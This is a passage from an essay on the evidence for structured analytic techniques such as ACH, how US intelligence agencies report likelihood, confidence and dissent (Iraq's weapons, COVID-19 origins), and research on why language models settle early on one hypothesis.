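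ACH didn't bring people's judgments any closer to what their own numbers implied. Both groups were far too cautious, with judgments that averaged 13 percentage points from 50% instead of 33. The six cases were three pairs, with the street artist and the gang member swapped, so a consistent person would have given mirrored answers. ACH users' answers differed by 22 points within a pair and the control group's by 18, a small difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to evidence that deserved none. A claim they thought had only a 50% chance of being true still influenced their ratings about a third as much as one they considered certain.

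Some experiments found little bias for ACH to correct. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Maegherman and colleagues in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. The students mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, with or without ACH. Dhami and colleagues gave evidence matrices to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

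Nine of the Dutch participants relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers added information that made the evidence for the favoured hypothesis less credible, only three of the nine changed their minds, compared with 98% of those who also weighed supporting evidence. The group is very small, but the result fits the criticism that ignoring supporting evidence discards information.

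The layout of the matrix may matter too. In a second study, with 161 university staff and students, 62% appeared to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses ran across the top, as in ACH. The share was 39% when the hypotheses ran down the side, which let people read all the evidence about one hypothesis in a single row. The researchers inferred this from a single task and want others to repeat the study.

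John Wilcox and David Mandel examined seven articles reporting six experiments in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They concluded that the technique has little or no overall benefit for judgment and may even harm it, though parts of it might help, and they advised agencies not to require it. Mandel helped run several of the experiments, so the review isn't fully independent. The experiments also provide little evidence about intelligence analysts, the people who matter most. Only 69 took part, according to the participant list in a reader's notes on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents.

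### Overcorrection and noise

Chang and Tetlock argued in 2016 that correcting one bias can produce its opposite, such as underconfidence in place of overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making the probabilities more extreme improved the forecasts. If ACH makes its users doubt their first answer, as Heuer reported, it could make underconfident forecasts worse. Similarly, analysts who concentrate on disproving hypotheses may reject a true one.

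Another objection is that structured techniques may increase random error. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) call the intelligence community's failure to consider this "noise neglect". Judgments can be wrong because they all lean the same way, which is bias, or because they scatter, which is noise. For a set of estimates of the same quantity:

> average squared error = bias² + variance

If analysts' estimates are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, their average squared error is 100 + 25, or 125. If a technique halves the bias to 5 points but doubles the standard deviation to 10, the average squared error is 25 + 100, which is also 125, so the estimates are no more accurate by this measure.

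Noise can enter ACH at many steps. For example, three analysts might agree that five items of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B. All of them rate the five items −1, so A's total is −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and gives it to all three items against B, for a total of −6, which puts A ahead. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third saves −2 for near-proof and rates all three −1, for a total of −3, which puts B ahead. Anyone who saw only their rankings would report that the experts disagreed, even though the analysts differ only in how they use the scale.

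### The case for the techniques

Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 structured techniques was more favorable, concluding that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base". But the review came before the larger experiments with ACH, and the studies available at the time were small and had mixed results. For example, Folker found in 2000 that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy on one problem but had little effect on another.

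Artner and colleagues instead read 63 finished intelligence papers: 29 CIA assessments, 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. By their descriptions, 18 of the papers visibly used a structured technique, sometimes only in a box or an appendix. These 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. The reviewers thought the techniques made the reasoning easier to follow, though many papers didn't explain where their scenarios came from.

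This evidence is modest because the reviewers relied on their own judgment of quality, didn't check accuracy, and called the work a pilot study. A paper built around several scenarios will also almost inevitably cover more outcomes than one that isn't. Still, covering more outcomes is part of giving a faithful account. The finding doesn't contradict the ACH experiments, because none of the 18 papers visibly used ACH. Most used scenarios, and the rest used techniques such as indicator lists, an assumptions check and a Team A/Team B exercise.

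Critics and defenders sometimes disagree about what a technique is for. Tetlock reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. Defenders can make a similar argument for ACH. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial issues where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. If the purpose of ACH is to leave that record, an average error of 0.26 rather than 0.21 on a puzzle about tribes matters little.

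But an audit trail is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the UK experiment, Dhami and colleagues judged that nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion inconsistent with their own analysis. None of the 16 control analysts whose work they could check did so. Those nine matrices showed a careful comparison of hypotheses that hadn't determined the answer. The audit trail still has some value, since a supervisor can notice such a mismatch when the steps are on paper and ask about it.

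### Assigned advocates and sincere dissenters

Research on devil's advocacy raises doubt about whether people can produce useful dissent on request. Artner and colleagues report that assigning an advocate doesn't necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already prefer. They cite, among other studies, *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), in which Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned advocates with people who sincerely disagreed.

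One plausible explanation is that listeners discount arguments from someone they know is playing a part. They may also feel that they have heard the other side and answered it. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss because he or she can respond to a weak answer and has reasons the group may not have considered.

A small experiment by Convertino and colleagues suggests the same thing. Nine groups of three students all used a collaborative version of ACH. Bias appeared in every group, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to establish much. If the pattern is real, though, who is in the group may matter more than which procedure they follow.

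Simpler exercises have had some success with individuals. Lord and colleagues found in 1984 that asking people to consider the opposite of what they believed could make them less likely to discount conflicting evidence. Research on criminal investigations has also found that considering alternative scenarios reduces bias. Like ACH, these exercises have people think seriously about other explanations, but they don't include its scoring.

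### Accuracy and disagreement

Most of these experiments measure how well a person working alone judges the evidence. The tribe puzzle had a single correct set of probabilities, so if two analysts disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. A technique that brought everyone to the correct figures would have earned a perfect score and left no dispute to report.

Expert disputes are more like the *Iowa* explosion, where the evidence doesn't settle the cause. Cheikes and colleagues asked participants to rate evidence and divide points, but not to write an account of the dispute.

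A direct test would start with analysts who really disagree. Some would use a structured technique before writing up the dispute and others wouldn't. The researchers would then ask readers what the positions were, who held them and why, and how much support each had. None of the experiments described here did this.

The RAND reviewers did find one paper that shows why such a test is needed. CIA analysts had used a Team A/Team B exercise to examine a country's political future, but readers couldn't tell from the paper whether any analysts actually disagreed or were only arguing two sides as an exercise. If the disagreement was real, readers also couldn't tell which view most analysts held.

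## How intelligence agencies report doubt and dissent

Weighing the hypotheses carefully does little good if readers can't tell from the finished paper what the analysts concluded or whether they agreed. US intelligence agencies have had common rules for reporting both since 2007, when Intelligence Community Directive 203 put the reform act of 2004 into practice. The disputes over Iraq's weapons and the origin of COVID-19 show which ways of reporting dissent work and how easily summaries leave it out.

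### What Directive 203 requires

The current directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, and has had minor amendments since. It tells analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
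| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts should also say how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, and why. They should describe how good their sources are, including any bias or motive to deceive. They should separate the intelligence from their own assumptions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives and list indicators that would change their view. They should also tell the reader about significant disagreements between agencies.

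These are most of the parts of a faithful account, but the directive doesn't specify where a paper should put a dissent or whether it should name the dissenters. It also calls for a clear main message up front and tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. Both instructions are sensible, since policymakers are busy and a report that never reaches a judgment is useless to them, but they also make a divided group of agencies more likely to give a single verdict.

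### One sentence, several ways

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the basis for that estimate is. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, illustrates the difference with two fictional countries. The versions below adapt its example.

> Sylvania may invade Freedonia tomorrow.

This gives neither likelihood nor confidence. "May" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 90% chance.

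> Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have high confidence in this judgment because intercepted orders, satellite images and a reliable source all support it.

> Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one source we have not been able to check.

The likelihood is the same in both, but a reader of the second should expect the estimate to change a lot when more information comes in.

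> We have low confidence that Sylvania will invade Freedonia tomorrow.

Here the reader can't tell whether the analysts think an invasion is unlikely or think it is likely but have poor evidence. To avoid this confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

> Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment.

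The university's paper calls this combination nonsensical. Weak evidence can't justify near-certainty, so the two measures are distinct but not independent.

A coin makes the difference easier to measure. Suppose you have tossed one coin 100 times and got 50 heads, and you have never tossed a second coin, which might be biased to any degree. Your best estimate of the chance of heads is 50% for both. Now each coin comes up heads three times in a row. If every degree of bias seemed equally plausible at the start, the standard formula is:

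> chance of heads next time = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

This gives 54/105, or about 51%, for the tested coin and 4/5, or 80%, for the untested coin. Both estimates started at 50%, but only the one for the tested coin deserved high confidence.

Real confidence levels are much less exact. The directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low", and agencies have used different criteria. According to the university's paper, analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default for most products, and senior readers have complained that they don't know what the levels mean. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a more precise system, with percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but then dropped it.

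### What readers think "likely" means

In 1951, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, discovered that words for likelihood can hide disagreement. An estimate had described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent, which was much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had agreed on the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the likelihood.

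Later experiments found similar variation. Heuer described one in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in the expression of probability and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most other terms. When David Budescu and colleagues tested phrases from climate reports on people in 24 countries, readers generally took them as less extreme than intended.

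Publishing a list of definitions doesn't help much. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. A clickable table, or a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made little difference. Agencies usually explain their terms in a separate text box, which is probably closer to these two formats than to the brackets.

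### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, after about three weeks' work, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate said that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

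The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it found no compelling evidence of a comprehensive programme and refused to predict a date. The majority's case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and cited technical experts at the Energy Department. The Energy Department agreed with INR about the tubes but still thought the nuclear programme had restarted, a distinction that a count of agencies for and against would have hidden.

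INR's dissent was only partly buried, although it is often remembered as a footnote. Its main objection ran to several paragraphs at the end of the key judgments, and the nuclear judgment referred readers to it. INR had also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but that comment appeared only in an annex, more than 80 pages into the document.

President George W. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government. That July, White House officials told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary, according to congressional aides responsible for the document.

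The public could not read the dissent. An unclassified white paper released that October mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name them and left out INR's broader objection. It also dropped phrases such as "we judge", so judgments read as facts. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these changes in 2004. After the invasion, US inspectors found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme.

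The estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes, including the nuclear one. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate didn't explain its confidence language. A single level also can't describe the confidence of agencies that disagree, and this one described only the majority's.

### The origin of COVID-19

ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, based on information up to August 2021, reported a split much more openly. All the agencies considered both natural infection from an animal and a laboratory-associated incident plausible. The second category included infection while collecting samples. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, and four agencies favoured a natural origin with low confidence. One agency, later identified as the FBI, favoured a laboratory-associated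 incident with moderate confidence, and three were undecided.

The assessment gave each side's case its own section. Analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals and that far more people handle animals in markets and on farms than in laboratories. Those who favoured a laboratory origin pointed to risky coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, sometimes conducted without adequate precautions, and to the first known clusters appearing only in Wuhan. The assessment attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific papers and treated gaps in both.

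Structured techniques also contributed. In a two-day ACH exercise, analysts found that most of the reporting was consistent with both hypotheses and judged the rest not credible. This fits the UK experiment, in which ACH helped analysts see which facts were useful. For example, the assessment found no diagnostic value in seemingly damning reports that several of the institute's researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, because the symptoms could have had other causes.

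The assessment also described what would change the agencies' views. Evidence that the first patients had worked in the animal trade would support a natural origin, while evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a very close relative before the outbreak would support the alternative. An annex listed questions for China to answer.

The wording was less careful. One sentence stated that most agencies "assess with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered", which combines confidence and likelihood in a way the directive forbids. A later section repeated the judgment without "probably". The assessment also counted agencies rather than analysts. Each of the three undecided agencies was counted once, though between them they included analysts who favoured a natural origin, others who favoured a laboratory origin and others who thought the two equally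 likely.

Even a short summary can preserve a dispute if its writers want it to. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins* is only two pages long, but it gives how many agencies held each view, how confident they were, the main reason they disagreed and what information might resolve the dispute.

By June 2023 the Energy Department had joined the FBI in favoring a research-related origin for COVID-19, while the CIA remained undecided, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it considered, with low confidence, a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible.

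| More likely origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | National Intelligence Council and four agencies |
| Laboratory-associated | FBI | FBI, Energy Department | FBI, Energy Department, CIA |
| Undecided | Three agencies | CIA and one other | One agency |

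CBS News reported that the CIA's change involved no new intelligence, so it didn't come from any of the discoveries on the 2021 list. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, William Burns, then the agency's director, had asked analysts to make a clear determination after years without one. Reanalysing old evidence can be a good reason to change a judgment, but the public statement gave no percentage, so readers couldn't tell how much the CIA's view had moved. In going from "we can't say" to "more likely, with low confidence", the agency may have moved from 50% to 75%, or only from 50% to 55% while becoming more willing to state which way it leaned.

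Others soon dropped the qualifications. The Daily Mail ran a headline saying that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, rated a misrepresentation. TribLive quoted the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, telling Fox News that the agency had assessed that a laboratory-related incident was the most likely cause, but the quoted remarks didn't mention low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19".

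In June 2026 ODNI, the office responsible for Directive 203, published a forced verdict of its own. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treats the laboratory origin as established and accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of helping to suppress it. The documents released with the statement were less certain, and U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe for …* found that the statement went further than the records appeared to. U.S. Right to Know is a nonprofit newsroom that has sued for records on COVID-19's origins and published many articles about a possible laboratory leak, so its caution is notable.

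The same release suggests that the 2021 assessment also left things out. In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to three scenarios: natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one. U.S. Right to Know reports that this analysis was previously undisclosed. Two of the three scenarios involve a laboratory, so if equal weight meant equal probability, the analysts put the chance of a laboratory origin at two-thirds. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, citing ODNI, instead describes the analysis as giving equal weight to laboratory and natural origins, which would make the chance one-half.

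There is also a dispute about whether the published positions represented the analysts' views. James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an ODNI review of the pandemic's origins, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that CIA analysts had repeatedly concluded between 2021 and 2023 that a laboratory leak was likely. He said managers had altered, buried or overridden their findings, but acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. A CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater". If Erdman is right, the CIA's "undecided" position in 2023 concealed its analysts' leaning toward a laboratory leak. Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that in November a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence was challenging ODNI's claim that it couldn't release more of it.

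At the end of 2026, the agencies' published positions are still divided, as the last column of the table shows. An accurate summary would report that more agencies favour a natural origin than a laboratory one, that the shifts since 2021 have been towards the latter, and that most of the judgments carry low confidence. It would also note that the current administration presents the matter as settled, because readers who have seen only its statements will otherwise wonder why the summary differs.

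### Evidence and agreement at the IPCC

Low confidence can mean that there is little evidence, or that there is plenty but experts interpret it differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

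For someone reporting a dispute, the separate ratings for evidence and agreement are more useful than the combined confidence level. A finding with limited evidence and high agreement needs more research, while one with robust evidence and low agreement needs an explanation of why experts read the same evidence differently. Both might be rated "medium confidence", and the IPCC's summaries usually give only the combined level. A low agreement rating also doesn't identify who disagrees, which the intelligence agencies' tally does in part.

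The IPCC also has a separate likelihood scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, while the US intelligence directive defines the word as 55–80%. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. An AI system that copies "likely" from both kinds of source into one answer will mislead readers unless it adds the numbers.

### AI summaries and Directive 203

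Nobody seems to have published a test of AI summaries against Directive 203. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, poses the research question of how to verify that a language model's intelligence summaries are objective, free of political influence and traceable to their sources. It notes that the same input can produce different summaries and that models sometimes invent sources.

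The closest tests concern cybersecurity. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), experts grade AI-written reports on hacking threats using criteria including accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity and proper attribution of sources. These criteria overlap with the directive's but don't cover whether a report separates likelihood from confidence or preserves a dissent. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), describes an evaluation with the same three stages as *CyberThreat-Eval*: triage, deep search and report drafting. Models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. The survey adds that researchers in the field consistently blur the difference between drafting a report and producing verified intelligence.

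Researchers could easily test whether a model preserves dissent by giving it the full 2021 COVID-19 assessment and asking for a two-page summary. They would then check whether the summary keeps the tally of agencies' positions, the confidence levels and the reasons, as ODNI's own summary did.

Such a test would need to check the content as well as the format, because a model can easily imitate the format. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), a fact-check on a personal website that appears to be AI-written, examines a claim about Directive 203. It follows the directive's style, with the main message first, a likelihood of 55–80%, a separate statement of high confidence and a reason for that confidence. But it wrongly states that "remote" is not one of the directive's terms, when the directive lists it as the alternative to "almost no chance".

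## Why language models settle early, and what delays it

A model that copies the layout of an intelligence report can still misreport a dispute if it settled on one position before considering the others. Researchers have suggested three reasons why a single model might settle too early: it writes in order, so what it writes first influences what follows; its training often rewards one correct answer; and the people who rate its answers may have to choose between responses they find equally acceptable. Experiments have tested the first reason much more than the others.

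### Early words and later ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An early guess in this reasoning becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) calls this "hypothesis lock-in". In its idealised account, the model first picks a hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones. It then writes its reasoning word by word, with each word depending on the question, the hypothesis and the reasoning so far. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence level based on the whole text. Words that fit the first hypothesis are more probable than words that contradict it, so the reasoning tends to support the initial guess. Heuer's analysts did much the same when they picked the likeliest answer and looked for evidence to support it. The account assumes that models rarely contradict themselves.

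*Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) tested lock-in fairly directly. The researchers kept the first 15% of a model's reasoning on a problem, had the same model write eight continuations, and measured how often these reached the right answer. The model struggled to recover from a bad start, even when the researchers added "wait" and "however" to make it reconsider. This is better evidence of lock-in than the benefit of a good start, which may help simply because it contains part of the solution. The finding may not apply to reports on expert disagreement, because a report can open with one side's case without containing any errors, whereas a bad start on a reasoning problem is a mistake.

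Ambiguous sentences are closer to a dispute, because more than one reading is defensible. If a woman was crossing a road, whether she "crossed" it depends on whether the word requires her to have reached the other side. *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (2026) compared having a model follow a single line of reasoning with having it state several readings. With a single line, models sometimes mistakenly assumed the action was complete and sometimes mistakenly rejected the claim outright. The researchers say this is consistent with early lock-in but does not measure it directly.

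### When the answer stops changing

Researchers can find out when a model settles by interrupting its reasoning at many points and asking for an answer each time. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, did this after every sentence. If the answer stopped changing at the seventh of ten sentences, they recorded a ratio of 0.7. On simple factual questions, the most common ratio was near zero, so the reasoning usually didn't change the answer. The most common ratio was about 0.8 on two sets of maths problems and 0.9 on harder science and maths questions. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that many answers never changed and that much of the reasoning came after the last change.

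Other experiments found that models settled later. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents' preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. Before that point, 68% of the sentences described the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested three fairly small models on puzzles with many valid solutions. It cut each trace at intervals, had the model continue from there several times, and counted how many continuations ended in the original solution. That share typically first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the trace, depending on the model and the size of the puzzle. These results don't fit the strong version of lock-in, in which the first guess decides everything.

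At each interruption, Liu and Wang had the model write its most probable answer. This method can make an open question look settled, because a model that only slightly preferred one answer would write the same answer as a model that was nearly certain of it. Sampling several continuations, as *Many Solutions, One Answer* did, would show the difference.

Settling early can also be appropriate, because a model that can already recall a simple fact doesn't need more reasoning. Liu and Wang stopped the reasoning once a model had given the same answer several times in a row. For one model, accuracy on simple factual questions rose from 35% to 38%, but accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 91% to 55%. On the maths problems, answers that had looked stable would therefore often have changed with more reasoning.

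These experiments didn't use questions on which experts disagree. A well-known dispute may be more like a factual question than a puzzle in this respect, because the model has probably read many people's answers to it and can give one without reasoning.

### Rewards for one correct answer

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check, and reward the model when its final answer matches. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 60% likely to be correct and answer B 40% likely. A model that always gives A earns an average reward of 0.6. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns less:

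> 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the checker accepts only A or B, a model gets no reward for replying "the evidence favours A but doesn't settle the matter", so its best policy is to answer A every time.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that such rewards make models settle too early. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, avoided reasoning models partly because training for those models favours a single answer that maximises reward, and the researchers needed many plausible hypotheses. They didn't test whether reasoning models would have done worse.

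*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) gave models an incomplete description of a fictional world and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. All the models scored above 80% when the world was simple and one hypothesis was missing, but accuracy fell sharply in complex worlds where several were missing. The missing hypotheses were all true together, so the test doesn't show whether a model can keep rival explanations open. Techniques for improving reasoning, including training with checkable rewards, generally helped a little, but Sun and Saparov point out that a checkable reward is difficult to define for questions with many valid answers.

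A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for matching a single answer and the other for assigning accurate probabilities to several. If the single-answer reward causes models to settle early, the first copy should drop alternatives sooner.

### What preference data can discard

One person might say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another might say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how developers can lose an acceptable answer from human feedback if they keep only the most popular response as the training target.

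Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI-written responses to 107 prompts, mostly about situations where people's values or backgrounds might affect what they find acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses, so keeping only one winner would discard other accepted responses.

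The judges accepted 65% of all the responses. If their judgments had been random and independent, each with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The 79% figure therefore shows that people often accept more than one response, but not that the responses represent distinct points of view. The judges' written reasons are better evidence for that, and some did reflect coherent local, practical or cultural perspectives.

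Picking a winner for each prompt also distorted how much support each position appeared to have. Responses in position A won 57 prompts and those in position B won 36, although judges accepted B's responses slightly more often overall, 220 times to 212. With only three judges per prompt, there must have been many ties, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule may explain much of A's lead.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a model on their data, so they couldn't test whether discarding these responses makes a model's answers narrower. The effect may be weaker in practice, because the scoring models that developers train on human preferences score every response, so two equally popular answers could both score highly. The language model might still learn to give only one of them, since either earns about the same reward and nothing encourages it to mention both.

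### Corrections that don't undo the first guess

A model that settles early might do little harm if it changed its answer when better information arrived. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, using conversations in which a user makes an ambiguous request and clarifies it later. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed product launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

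The main test used 290 writing, planning and coding tasks with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate run of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each final answer met the clarified request and scored it for "contamination", meaning traces of the interpretation the user had ruled out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 42.8% when it came after. Flash's rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. Contamination was about twice as high in coding as in writing, probably because an early assumption about a program affects its whole structure. A report organised around one side's view of a dispute may be similarly hard to fix by adding a paragraph about the other side.

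Common ways of keeping track of a conversation didn't solve the problem. Replacing the conversation with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised contamination. Of the summaries examined, 62.5% presented an open question as settled. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, even though models openly committed to a wrong interpretation in their reasoning only 7.5% of the time.

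The obvious remedy is to have the model keep several interpretations in play. Lin and colleagues tried this with one, three and five hypotheses, and the two models responded in opposite ways:

| Hypotheses kept | Success rate of Pro | Success rate of Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Three | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Five | 19.1% | 5.0% |

Even the best of these figures is far below the 43.2% that the models averaged with only the ordinary conversation. The comparison may not be fair, though, because in another experiment by the same researchers, models that kept a record of a single interpretation succeeded 44.6% of the time. Something else about the hypothesis test must have made success much rarer.

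Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again worked better. In a small test, this raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and reduced measured contamination to zero. In another small test, models responding to the ambiguous request committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time when they answered directly and 27% of the time when they listed their assumptions first. When the model resolved the ambiguity before starting and then wrote the answer afresh, there were no wrong commitments and no contamination.

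Lin and colleagues caution that these are small tests of instructions and not a general solution. They used two models from one company, one of which was also the judge. The effect of order may partly reflect a tendency to give more weight to recent text.

### Listing hypotheses and updating them

A list of hypotheses gives a model the possibilities, but to update, the model must also change how much weight each one gets when evidence arrives. Lin and colleagues argue that a model has to represent the possibilities, track what is unresolved, revise its beliefs and drop whatever the evidence has ruled out. Their lists supplied only part of this, and contamination was higher with a list (1.03) than with the ordinary conversation (0.18).

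The dispute about young workers and AI shows the difference. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely and exactly one is true. The Danish study then finds that the fall in employment was unrelated to which firms had adopted AI. The chances of that result in this table are illustrative:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the Danish result if true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms need fewer beginners | 33% | 0.2 | 14% |
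| Demand has weakened | 33% | 0.6 | 43% |
| Firms reorganised for other reasons | 33% | 0.6 | 43% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. A model that only lists hypotheses would give the same three explanations before and after the study. Dropping the first explanation would go too far, because it still has a 14% chance of being true.

Lin and colleagues propose a procedure that removes every interpretation a user's clarification contradicts. That makes sense for a memo, because the user knows what they meant. In an expert dispute, nobody has the authority to rule out positions this way, and a position belongs in the account as long as a meaningful number of experts hold it, even if new evidence counts against it.

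### Solving murder mysteries

Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, built PRISM, a framework that applies investigative techniques to murder mysteries. It outperformed general-purpose reasoning strategies on all ten models they tested, regardless of model size. The stage that structures the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the improvement that didn't come from filtering the information. The researchers conclude that telling a model what to analyse helps more than having it produce more lines of reasoning.

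The mysteries came from *MuSR* (2023), a set of computer-generated reasoning problems. Each story contains facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, and only the murderer has all three. The stories also include irrelevant distractions, such as a suspect's links to a gang.

*ABACUS* (2026) tested a different system on the same kind of mystery, and one of its cases shows how structure can help. Someone has poisoned Murray with bleach, and both suspects, Gloria and Chris, had access to it. Gloria wanted revenge because Murray had leaked her choreography to a rival. Chris, a coach, is connected to an old report about a player who accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. Working alone, the model Kimi accused Chris. It suggested that Murray might have been threatening to expose or blackmail him, which the story never mentions.

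ABACUS instead asks the model about each suspect's means, opportunity and motive separately. For each question, the model gives probabilities that the support is strong, partial or absent. A program outside the model scores these levels of support as 1, 0.5 and 0, averages the scores weighted by their probabilities, and adds up the results.

| Suspect | Means | Opportunity | Motive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
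| Chris | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.55 |
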